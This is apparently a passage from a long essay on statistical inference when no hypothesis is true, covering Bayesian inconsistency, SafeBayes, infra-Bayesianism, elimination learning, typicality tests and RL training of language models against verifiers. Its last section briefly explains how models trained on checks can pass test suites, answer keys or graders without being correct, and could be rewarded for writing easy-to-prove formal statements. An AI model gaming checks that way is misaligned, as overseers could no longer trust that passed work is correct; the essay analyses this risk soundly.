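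Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, uses the same example with rates of 20% and 80%. He also considers a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so that 80% is the closer hypothesis. The posterior then settles on 80%, but slowly. After 50 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has about a 10% chance of being level with or ahead of the better one, whereas if the true rate were 80%, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. The reasoner is still wrong after the posterior settles. With rates of 40% and 60% and a true rate of 51%, for example, she ends up permanently certain of 60%.

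A forecaster who never updated her even odds on the two hypotheses would have given heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 on every toss, which is the true probability. A mixture of two false hypotheses can therefore predict better than either of them.

### Grünwald's regression experiment

Including every rate between 40% and 60% among the hypotheses would solve the coin problem. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that a similar failure can arise in linear regression, a widely used statistical method. Linear regression models an outcome as a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. The standard version assumes that the noise has the same variance for all input values.

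In the main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a fair coin toss for each data point. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the inputs were independent random numbers, and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The Bayesian method could choose between, or average over, models that used 0 to 50 of the inputs, or 0 to 100 in a second version. The four-input model contained the correct weights, so the only false assumption was that the noise variance is constant. For comparison, they ran the same method on data without the zero points, where that assumption was true. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

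When the assumption held, the method did very well, and raising the limit from 50 inputs to 100 made almost no difference. When it failed, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs and underestimated its errors. Van Ommen reports that the squared error was about three times that of the best model up to about 100 observations. The method eventually recovered, but much later with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. They do not prove this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for an artificial classification problem in 2007. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems with these data.

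The zero points favor overfitting even though they lie exactly on the correct line. At zero, the overfitted models agree with one another and predict the outcome with very little spread, so their mixture gains a lot of log-likelihood on these points, which make up half the data. Elsewhere its predictions are wrong, but the loss there is smaller than the gain. In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture had outscored the best single model by more than 30 nats. A Bayesian who trusted her model and prior would have given such an event a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

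So the posterior that got the regression line wrong was predicting very well by log-loss. Van Ommen concludes that someone who cares only about log-loss should keep using ordinary Bayesian inference. The wrong line is a problem for people who want to know the line itself. This problem cannot arise in this form if the class is convex, meaning that every mixture of its members is also a member, because then no mixture can predict better than the best member. For this regression, a convex class would have to include every possible mixture of bell curves as a description of the noise, which is impractical.

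### Giving the likelihood less weight

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ

Ordinary Bayesian inference has w = 1, and at w = 0 the data have no influence. Their method, SafeBayes, learns w from the data. It scores each candidate value by the expected log-loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, so the score excludes any advantage from mixing the hypotheses' predictions. In the coin example, an even mixture of the two hypotheses has a loss of 0.693 nats per toss, and a random pick between them has an expected loss of 0.714.

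SafeBayes did much better than ordinary inference on the data with points at zero. It needed about twice as many observations there as on the ordinary data to reach the same error, which is expected because half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary inference. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data resemble it.

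In the coin example, fixing w at 0.01 means that the log-odds after 10,000 tosses are typically 0.4 instead of 40, so the reasoner stays suitably undecided. But after 100 million tosses they are typically 40 again. And if the 60% hypothesis is true, she needs about 5,700 tosses instead of 57 to reach expected odds of 99 to 1. A fixed positive weight also doesn't change which hypothesis is closest to the truth in KL divergence. It can help the posterior concentrate on that hypothesis, but this doesn't help if the hypothesis gives the wrong answer.

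Jewson reviews methods that address that problem by replacing log-loss with another measure of misfit. Minimizing absolute error, for example, gives the median. For the instrument with recording errors of 100, the median is 0.01, whereas the mean is 1. But if all the readings followed a bell curve, the median would need about 57% more of them to be as precise as the mean. Different losses also lead to different pseudo-true values when the model is wrong, so the statistician must know which question she is asking before choosing a loss.

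### When to believe a pseudo-true value

Andrews and colleagues ask what a Bayesian would have to believe to treat a pseudo-true value as the truth. They leave out sampling error by assuming that she knows the distribution of the data exactly. In a simple case of their set-up, three enormous studies estimate the same effect by different methods and get 10, 12 and 14. Because the studies disagree, a model in which every method is exactly right is false. The value that minimises the squared misfit is 12.

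To be nearly certain of 12, she must have thought from the start that the methods' errors were almost certainly tiny and that large errors were extraordinarily improbable, as under a narrow bell curve. When she sees the disagreement, she concludes that the errors are as small as the results allow, which singles out 12. Andrews and colleagues find this hard to defend in many economic applications, since she must keep assuming minimal error after learning that the model is badly wrong.

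The conclusion is also fragile. Suppose she gives even a one-in-a-million chance to a broader distribution of errors. If her main prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each error, the disagreement between the studies lowers its probability density by a factor of e⁴⁰⁰, so the broader distribution almost entirely determines her posterior. As the main prior gets narrower, her posterior converges to what it would have been under the broader distribution alone. She also doesn't become certain if the main prior has heavy tails, which leave errors much larger than expected fairly probable.

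Andrews and colleagues offer an alternative interval, which is centred on the pseudo-true value and widens as the misfit grows. For results of 10, 12 and 14, the 95% interval runs from 7.0 to 17.0, and for 9, 12 and 15 it runs from 4.5 to 19.5. The more familiar approach of fixing an upper limit on the total error can produce a narrower range as the misfit grows. If the sum of the three squared errors can be at most 20, the effect must lie between 10 and 14 for the first set of results and between 11.2 and 12.8 for the second.

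Their interval is correct on average for every prior in a class that treats the errors as zero on average and equally probable in every direction. Methods with a shared flaw violate that assumption. If all three studies overstate the effect by 10 on top of their separate errors, the true effect is 2, but we can't detect this from how much the studies disagree. The training lottery supplies only one equation for one unknown, so it provides no disagreement to measure.

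### Adding hypotheses along the way

A more direct remedy is to add the missing hypothesis once somebody thinks of it. Ordinary Bayesian inference does not allow this, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn therefore proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism. In some versions, the reasoner reserves part of her prior for a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has formulated yet. When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, she gives it some of the catch-all's probability.

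Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a reasoner who keeps adding hypotheses can lose the guarantee that her forecasts will converge to the true probabilities, even after the true hypothesis is on her list. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and somebody has already proposed that hypothesis. If new hypotheses keep arriving, each implying that the next toss will certainly be tails, and she gives each one a probability of 20%, her forecast for tails never settles at the correct 10%. The guarantee still holds if she eventually stops adding hypotheses, but nobody knows when the true one has been included and it is time to stop.

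A hypothesis invented after seeing the data can get a substantial posterior even if its prior is small, because it can give those data a probability of 1. One example is the hypothesis that a conjurer fixed the exact sequence of coin tosses in advance. The true hypothesis gives a typical run of ten tosses a probability of about 0.04, so the conjurer hypothesis gets a posterior above 10% with a prior of only 1 in 200. After 100 tosses, a prior of one in a quadrillion is enough for a similar posterior.

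Sterkenburg and de Heide let new hypotheses compete only on future data. The reasoner takes a new hypothesis's prior from the catch-all and acts as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as she did. They prove that this restores a version of the guarantee, but it also prevents old evidence from ever supporting a new theory. Suppose that in the 40%-or-60% example someone proposes a fair coin after 10,000 tosses, when heads are ahead by 100. The old tosses favour the fair coin over the 60% hypothesis by about 184 nats, which would be decisive if they counted. Under this rule, a new hypothesis that starts at 1% instead needs about 450 more tosses to reach expected odds of 99 to 1. The rule also cannot help until someone has thought of the fair coin.

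### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that its purpose is to analyse learning agents when one cannot assume that the environment is among their hypotheses. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent prefers the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. The truth then only has to lie in one of the sets. An agent can have a hypothesis about the part of the world it understands and leave the rest open.

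For the coin, such a hypothesis might be that the chance of heads on each toss is between 40% and 60%, a range that includes the fair coin without singling it out. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet on heads that wins 0.90 or loses 1. A Bayesian who has become nearly certain of the 60% hypothesis expects to gain 0.14 per bet, but loses 0.05 on average because the coin is fair. The infra-Bayesian agent calculates a worst case of −0.24 and refuses the bet.

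If winning bets pay 1.10 instead, the agent still refuses, because the worst case is −0.16. This time it misses an average gain of 0.05. Widening the set makes it more likely to include the truth but weakens the guarantee, and a set that includes every possibility guarantees almost nothing. The theory therefore relaxes the requirement of realizability without removing it. It also mainly guarantees a level of performance, so the agent can do acceptably well without ever finding out that the coin is fair.

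### Whether there is a true distribution

All of this assumes that a true distribution produced the data and that the class either contains it or does not. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, deny that such distributions exist. They imagine a bank with millions of records, only three of which match an applicant's exact combination of income and other attributes. Two of those three people defaulted. Calling two thirds the applicant's true probability of default would be odd, since one more record could change the figure greatly. The figure also depends on whether the analyst chooses a population covering ten years or twenty.

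They propose to reason about finite populations instead. Suppose an analyst trains a classifier on l cases from a population and applies it to the remaining cases, of which there are at least as many. Their theorem, which adapts a classic result by Vladimir Vapnik, limits the share of possible training sets for which any classifier in the class has error rates on the two groups that differ by more than ε:

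share < 9 × (2l)ʰ / h! × exp(−ε²l/4)

The VC dimension, h, measures how flexible the class is. It is 3 for straight lines that divide points in a plane. With 15,000 training cases, the error rates differ by more than ten percentage points for at most 0.2% of the possible training sets. This holds even if no line is correct, so the result requires neither a true distribution nor a realizable class. However, it does not guarantee a low error rate, and because it only counts possible training sets, it does not show that the actual one is typical. For example, a bank that trains on past borrowers and lends to future ones has not drawn the two groups at random from the same population.

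Höltgen and Williamson accept that a true distribution can be a useful idealisation in very stable settings such as gambling devices. Their objection makes it harder to say what a misspecified model of credit default has missed. But whatever one thinks about probabilities, the reasoner with the two coin hypotheses makes a wrong forecast about a finite set of events. When she is sure of the 60% hypothesis, she expects about 6,000 heads in the next 10,000 tosses and gets about 5,000.

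### When a false model is good enough

Many scientists accept that all their models are false but see no reason to stop using them. *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry*, which discusses a statistical test of whether all life has a common ancestor, argues that a useful test should favour the right hypothesis under any model close enough to the truth. If the result changes with minor details, such as whether the model allows rates of evolution to vary, the test is only useful to someone who already knows the true model. Scientists can check for this by varying the doubtful assumptions and seeing whether the answer changes.

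Fuchs (2026), in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence*, goes further and recommends deliberately choosing a few false hypotheses. The set of all possible distributions is too large to search with limited data, so he would first use some well-spaced hypotheses to find the right region and then refine them. In his simplest example, a researcher wants to know whether a treatment has an effect large enough to matter. She compares two recovery rates, the known rate without treatment and that rate plus the smallest relevant effect, and stops when one has a posterior probability of 95%.

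Suppose 30% of patients recover without treatment and the smallest relevant effect is ten percentage points, so a trial compares the hypotheses that 30% or 40% recover with treatment. If the true rate with treatment is 45%, both hypotheses are false, but the evidence favours 40% by 0.045 nats per patient on average. The trial typically ends after about 70 patients with the correct conclusion that the treatment has a relevant effect. If the true rate is 35%, the effect is too small to matter, but the two hypotheses are almost equally close to the truth. The trial then lasts about 200 patients on average and still ends with 95% confidence in one of them. In roughly half of such trials, that hypothesis is 40%, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the treatment has a relevant effect.

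## Inference by ruling out what could not hold

Ranking hypotheses by likelihood always puts one first, even if all of them are false. The alternative is to discard the hypotheses that conflict with an observation or an accepted constraint and keep the rest unranked. This approach gives no weight to repetition, so a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white even if a million texts make it.

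### How quickly elimination works

Suppose a class contains a finite number of rules, |H|, each of which answers yes or no in every case, and one of the rules is always right. A learner sees m cases, drawn independently from some source, together with the correct answers. She discards every rule that gets any of these cases wrong. She can't discard the true rule, but she may be left with some bad ones.

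Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of cases from the source. The chance that a particular bad rule gets all m cases right is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad rules, so

P(some bad rule survives) ≤ |H| × (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ |H| × exp(−εm)

If the learner accepts a risk of δ, she can set the last expression equal to δ and solve for m:

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6.9 + 3.0, so about 200 cases are enough. With a probability of at least 95%, every surviving rule is right in at least 95% of new cases. For a million rules, about 340 cases are enough. Computer scientists call a method with this guarantee probably approximately correct, or PAC.

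If no rule is always right, the learner has to compare error rates instead and choose the rule with the fewest mistakes. For this to work, each rule's observed error rate should be within ε/2 of its true rate. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given rule violates this is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). Adding up the chances for all the rules gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

For the same 1,000 rules, this comes to about 8,500 cases. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only puts the chosen rule's error rate within five percentage points of the best rule's, which could be 30%.

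The gap between 200 and 8,500 cases is the strongest argument for using elimination where it applies. If one rule is perfect, a single mistake is enough to rule out a bad one, and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time has only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of getting through 200 cases without a mistake. Telling an error rate of 30% from one of 35% takes far more data, because with 200 cases the observed rate typically differs from a true rate of 30% by about three points through chance alone.

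Both bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) notes that this assumption often fails when people use a trained system in the real world. For finite realizable classes, it sketches a proof that allows the two sources to differ, provided both belong to the same convex set of distributions.

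### The only remaining explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about a similar choice. According to inference to the best explanation, we should favour the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. In Carl Hempel's model of statistical explanation, a hypothesis explains an event better if it makes the event more probable, so the best explanation is the one with the highest likelihood.

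In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2024) defends inference to the only explanation, in which scientists list potential explanations and then look for further evidence that undermines all but one. He argues that nobody has shown why the hypothesis that would explain most should be true. For example, predicting diabetes from a handful of genes would be very useful, but that is no reason to think that anyone can do it.

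Suppose patients who take a certain drug recover more often than others. Perhaps the drug cures them, or wealthy people are both more likely to take it and more likely to recover. The first hypothesis is simpler because it needs only one causal link, but Woodward points out that scientists do not accept a causal claim for being simpler. If they can, they run a randomised trial. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that any common cause explains the difference, even one that nobody has thought of.

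Physicists have excluded whole classes of theories of gravity in a similar way. They describe the possible theories using a small set of measurable parameters and principles, such as the equivalence principle, which implies that all bodies fall alike in a gravitational field. Precise tests of that principle count against every theory that violates it, whether or not anyone has formulated the theory. This is Woodward's answer to the objection that scientists can eliminate only hypotheses they have conceived.

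Woodward's example of smoking and lung cancer is less clear-cut. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both. If smoking causes cancer, heavier smokers should have more cancer and filters should reduce the risk. To account for such findings, a defender of the gene hypothesis would have to add that some variants make people smoke more and also give them more cancer, while others make them prefer filters and give them less. No observation strictly contradicts this hypothesis, but its many special assumptions count against it. Woodward accepts this kind of consideration, which he calls tuning, as the one important exception to his view, and compares it to the penalty that AIC places on extra parameters.

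### When no observation is decisive

Elimination also depends on accurate observations. If each recorded answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the true rule has only about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of fitting all 200 cases, so a learner who follows the method strictly will probably discard it.

Some hypotheses are compatible with any finite set of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two hypotheses about swans, that all but finitely many are white and that all but finitely many are black. Someone who believes the first can treat every black swan as one more exception and never change her mind. A method that switches hypotheses whenever more than 70% of the observed swans have the other colour will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, if one of the two is true. According to a theorem in the entry, a method can reliably find the true hypothesis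 if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable alternatives, such as "at most one swan is black" and "at most two swans are black".

Data cannot contradict a statistical hypothesis that gives them a positive probability, so Jiang and colleagues propose replacing contradiction with a "typicality principle". Under this principle, a hypothesis is unwarranted if the data would be sufficiently atypical were it true. They measure atypicality with a goodness-of-fit test, whose p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of data at least as unusual as those observed.

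A hypothesis can fail this test even if it has the highest likelihood. Suppose again that a fair coin produces the data and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. After 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads, a Bayesian who started with even odds is virtually certain of 60%. But under that hypothesis there should be about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49. The observed number is 19 standard deviations too low, and it is even further from the 4,000 expected under the 40% hypothesis. A test based on the number of heads rejects both hypotheses, which shows that the list is incomplete, something the likelihood ratio between them could not have shown.

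Whether a test rejects a hypothesis depends on which feature of the data it uses. A machine that alternates heads and tails produces exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, so the fair-coin hypothesis passes a test based on the number of heads. It fails a test based on the number of switches between heads and tails, which is 9,999 instead of the expected 5,000 or so. But anyone who tries enough features after seeing the data will find one that makes even the true hypothesis look bad.

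### A worked case: the length of a vector

Jiang and colleagues apply their principle to a problem that the statistician Charles Stein posed in the 1950s. Suppose an inspector measures how far each of 100 parts deviates from its specified size, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. She wants to know the overall deviation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared true deviations.

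The maximum-likelihood estimate of each part's deviation is its reading, so the estimate of the overall deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. But the errors inflate that sum by about 1 per part. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the true overall deviation is 12.65. Its square is 160, so the squared readings should add up to about 260, which gives an estimate of 16.1. One of their samples gave 16.10. Measuring more parts does not help, since another 100 parts of exactly the right size would raise the estimate to about 19.

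Now suppose the overall deviation were 16.1. The squared readings would then add up to about 359, with a standard deviation of 35, but the observed sum is 259. A sum that low would occur in only about one sample in 1,000, so we reject 16.1 under the typicality principle, even though it has the highest likelihood. If we discard every value that would put the observed sum in the lowest or highest 2.5% of possible sums, the remaining values run from about 10.4 to 14.9, a range that includes the true value.

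Jiang and colleagues still use the likelihood. To get a single estimate, they maximise

log-likelihood + λ × log(p-value)

At λ = 0 this is ordinary maximum likelihood. In a sample for which maximum likelihood gives about 15.9, setting λ to 10 gives about 12.4. They set λ by hand and leave open how to choose it from the data. They also report similar performance from another likelihood method, which uses only the sum of the squared readings and ignores how that sum is divided among the parts. A defender of likelihood can so argue that the inspector, like the laboratory that weighed each object twice, applied the method to the wrong summary of the data.

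### From typicality to error guarantees

Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews a more general method. It gives each hypothesis θ a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how possible the hypothesis remains after the data. The calculation starts from the relative likelihood R, which is the likelihood of θ divided by the highest likelihood of any hypothesis. The possibility of θ is then the probability, if θ were true, of getting data with a relative likelihood at least as low as the one observed:

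possibility of θ = P_θ [R(new data, θ) ≤ R(observed data, θ)]

For example, suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. The fair-coin hypothesis has a relative likelihood of 0.44. A fair coin gives a value that low or lower when it lands heads at most three times or at least seven. This happens in 34% of runs, so the hypothesis has a possibility of 0.34. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads 30% of the time has a relative likelihood of 0.034 and a possibility of 0.039. A statistician who discards every hypothesis with a possibility of 0.05 or less rules out the 30% hypothesis and keeps the fair coin.

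Martin's main theorem is that, for any threshold α, the true hypothesis has a possibility of α or less in at most a fraction α of samples. A statistician who discards hypotheses with a possibility of 0.05 or less therefore discards the true one in at most 5% of samples. Unlike the convergence theorems for likelihood, this holds for samples of any size. The method can also assess broader claims. For example, the possibility of "this coin favours tails" is the highest possibility of any rate of heads below 50%. The support for a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, and a false claim receives support above 95% in at most 5% of samples.

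Posterior probabilities do not have this property. Martin discusses the false confidence theorem, which Michael Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. The theorem is that for any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over the parameter values, there are false claims to which the method gives a high probability in nearly all samples. Some of these claims are contrived, such as the claim that a coin's rate of heads differs by more than a billionth from a number that is in fact its true rate.

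But false confidence also affects ordinary questions. Suppose the inspector starts with a flat prior, which treats all possible deviations of each part as equally probable. Her posterior for each part is then centred on the reading with a standard deviation of 1. This uncertainty raises the expected sum of squares by 100, from 259 to 359. She is more than 99.9% sure that the overall deviation exceeds 15, although it is 12.65. A Bayesian can reply that a flat prior is a bad choice here and that real knowledge about the parts would correct it. Martin's argument concerns cases without such knowledge.

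Martin points out that a method that gives every claim a possibility of 1 never discards the truth, so it is valid, but it is useless because it rules nothing out. To be informative, a method also has to exclude as many false hypotheses as it can, so he ranks hypotheses by relative likelihood. He calls this ranking arguably the best because it uses the model and the data most efficiently.

The ranking always gives the hypothesis with the highest likelihood a possibility of 1, even if it fits the data badly. In the example with 5,050 heads, the 60% hypothesis has a possibility of 1, although a goodness-of-fit test overwhelmingly rejects it. The error guarantee depends on the truth being among the hypotheses, and we cannot tell from the possibilities alone when it is not.

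### Too many survivors

Even with perfect observations, elimination can leave a vast number of hypotheses. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a Transformer that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers without error but may fail on four-digit ones. If we count leading zeros, there are 64 pairs of three-digit numbers and 256 pairs of four-digit numbers, so the training examples don't cover 192 of the four-digit pairs. If a rule can give any five-digit answer to each of these, about 10²⁸⁹ rules fit the examples perfectly. All of them add three-digit numbers correctly, as the sample bound guarantees, but nearly all get longer sums wrong.

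Newtonian mechanics has the same limitation. Lopez-Paz cites Nozick's point that any successful theory may only match, in the range tested, a true theory that nobody has thought of. Woodward replies that physicists now understand such theories as claims about how quantities depend on one another within a limited range. Within its range, Newton's theory of gravity has no known rival that fits the evidence and makes substantively different predictions. This reply answers Nozick's point by claiming less, which is reasonable for Newton's theory but does not help someone who has seen only three-digit sums and needs to work out a four-digit one.

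As with the conjurers, likelihood gives no reason to choose one surviving rule over another, but a preference for simplicity does. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, in which either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some time t are green and the rest are blue. After 100 green emeralds, the first hypothesis is still possible, and so are infinitely many versions of the second. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald turns up will reach the truth after changing her mind at most once, whereas someone who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never reach it if all emeralds are green.

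A theorem in the entry generalises this. If a method keeps its changes of mind to the minimum possible in the worst case, every hypothesis it adopts is the simplest one that fits the evidence. Simplicity here depends on which hypotheses observations can verify, not on the language used to describe them. The theorem implies only that starting with simple hypotheses avoids unnecessary changes of mind, not that the world is simple. It requires that some evidence can conclusively establish or refute a hypothesis, which is usually impossible in statistics.

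### When the list omits the truth

If the list omits the truth, elimination may rule out every hypothesis, which reveals the problem. But it may also leave a false one, and an investigator who believes her list is complete will accept it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves that it is generally impossible to tell from data whether a class is realizable.

Medical records can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose there are 10 million possible records, all equally common, and a model gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery. In one world, each patient's recovery is like the toss of a fair coin, so the model is exactly right. In another world, the record completely determines whether the patient recovers, but there is no pattern across records, so the model is off by 0.5 for every patient.

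Telling these worlds apart requires seeing the same record at least twice and checking whether the outcomes differ. In a sample of 100 patients, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 2,000. Without a repeat, the outcomes look like coin tosses in both worlds, so neither a likelihood nor a test of typicality can distinguish them. For any given sample size, no method does appreciably better than guessing if the number of possible records is large enough.

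### What elimination needs from likelihood

Elimination can do without likelihood only if the hypotheses make definite predictions and the observations are reliable. In that case the two methods agree, because a rule gives the recorded answers a probability of either 1 or 0. If each recorded answer has a probability η of being wrong, a rule that conflicts with k of m answers has a likelihood of

ηᵏ × (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

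With η at 1%, each conflict divides a rule's likelihood by 99 instead of reducing it to zero. Among 200 answers, the true rule will have about two conflicts, and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time will have about twelve. Choosing the rule with the fewest conflicts is the same as maximum likelihood, and it usually selects the true rule. Strict elimination is the special case in which η is zero.

Likelihood is also useful when observations are reliable but show only part of the truth. Suppose a film service wants to list all the films each customer would enjoy, but for each customer, it knows of only one film they enjoyed. It can eliminate any hypothesis that leaves that film off the customer's list, but it can never eliminate the hypothesis that every customer enjoys every film.

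*Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning* (2024) analyses maximum likelihood for problems of this kind, assuming that each example is picked at random from the correct answers. A hypothesis that lists n films for a customer then gives each film a probability of 1/n. Maximum likelihood discards the hypotheses that conflict with the examples and selects the remaining one with the shortest lists, measured by the sum of log n. If the true lists contain ten films each and a rival's lists contain the same ten plus ten more, one example from each of ten customers favours the truth by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

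A program can rank hypotheses without settling on the most probable one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator and keeps a top set of models of that person's behaviour. A model stays in the set if its posterior probability is at least a fixed fraction of the total for all models at least as probable. With posteriors of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% and a fraction of one tenth, the program keeps the first two models. When the models in the top set predict different actions, the program queries the demonstrator.

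This combines the caution of elimination with a ranking based partly on likelihood. The program doesn't need to identify the true model as long as the remaining models lead to the same action. But its guarantee holds only if the true model is in the class, a condition the paper concedes is infeasible in many contexts. If the fraction is too large, the program may also drop the true model early on. Choosing the fraction well requires an estimate of the true model's prior probability, and the paper offers no general way to obtain one.

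## Training models against checks

Engineers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models after pretraining. A model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more probable.

RLVR can be read as a practical way to train models toward realizable answers, since an accepted answer has met a constraint that rejected ones violate. This is an interpretation, as researchers in the field write about rewards and correctness and rarely use the word "realizable".

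### The two objectives side by side

Let P be the source of the texts, π the model being trained, and π₀ the pretrained model. The reward r(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts answer y and 0 otherwise.

maximum likelihood: maximise the average of log π(y) over texts y from P

RLVR: maximise the average of r(y) over answers y from π, minus λ × KL(π‖π₀)

RLVR averages over the model's own answers, rather than over what people wrote, as maximum likelihood does. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the pretrained model, and some developers set it to zero. The penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which is practical here because engineers can compute the probabilities that both models assign to an answer.

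A little algebra shows where the RLVR objective leads. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective then equals λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π is π*. At the optimum, the odds of an accepted answer are therefore exp(1/λ) times what they were before. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives a more general version of this formula.

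Suppose that many writers have named what they think is a prime number between 50 and 60. The right answers are 53 and 59, but 57 (3 × 19) and 51 (3 × 17) also look prime. A pretrained model matches the writers exactly, and a verifier accepts only primes:

| Answer | Writers and pretrained model | RLVR, λ = 0.5 | RLVR, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (wrong) | 50% | 15.5% | under 0.01% |
| 53 (right) | 30% | 68.5% | 85.7% |
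| 51 (wrong) | 15% | 4.6% | under 0.01% |
| 59 (right) | 5% | 11.4% | 14.3% |

Training a maximum-likelihood model on more text from the same writers would leave its share of right answers at 35%. RLVR with λ at 0.5 raises that share to 80%. The model gains this accuracy by fitting the writers' answers less well, which raises its average log-loss on them from 1.14 to 1.62.

In every column, 53 is six times as probable as 59. The verifier accepts both, and the penalty preserves their pretrained ratio, so likelihood still ranks the answers that pass the check. Without the penalty, any distribution over 53 and 59 is equally good, including one that never produces 59.

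The formula also implies that right answers become more probable on every question where the pretrained model gives them a nonzero probability. A model at this optimum would do at least as well as the pretrained one given the same number of attempts, however many, but real training does not always achieve this.

### Learning from samples

A language model has far too many possible answers to compute the optimum directly, so engineers approach it by sampling. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. The "advantage" of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers out of 16 pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

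The best-known experiment is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company trained a pretrained model by GRPO without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model received a reward when its final answer matched a known one or its program passed test cases, and a further reward for using the required format. The model, called R1-Zero, wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses can't explain these results.

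R1-Zero also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the reward did not penalize. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became more readable but performance fell slightly.

### What acceptance certifies

Checking a model's answer against an answer key shows only whether the final answer matches, and the reasoning before it may still be wrong or irrelevant. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when its reasoning is cut short, and whether another model can work out the answer from that reasoning. On tasks where both measures were low after training, training without any written reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training with it.

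Passing a test suite shows only that a program is correct on the tested cases. Suppose a program is meant to recognise prime numbers, but it only checks whether numbers above 5 are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. It classifies every number from 2 to 48 correctly but calls 49 prime, so it passes if the tests stop at 48. Random tests help, but as with any elimination, screening more candidate programs takes more tests.

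A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. The user states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker verifies that each step of the proof follows from the axioms and definitions by permitted rules. Unless the checker has a bug, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement for all cases, including those nobody has tried. Nozick's variation condition is hard to apply to logical truths, but we can apply it to the claim that a particular text is a proof, because the checker would reject the text if a step were invalid.

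The checker can't certify that the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, the statement becomes trivial, since 0 + n = n, and a proof of it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. The risk is greater if the model writes the formal statement itself, because training then rewards statements that are easy to prove, whether or not they express the original question.

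A high score from a human or model grader shows only that the grader approved of the answer. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using preferences from another of its language models. Reynolds predicts that feedback from human preferences will improve how well answers suit a conversation before it improves their connection to the facts. The experiments on fluency and on witnesses' confidence suggest why, since people often prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

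### Does training add new solutions?

R1-Zero's gains could come from new abilities or from more frequent use of old ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving each model many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers passes the check.

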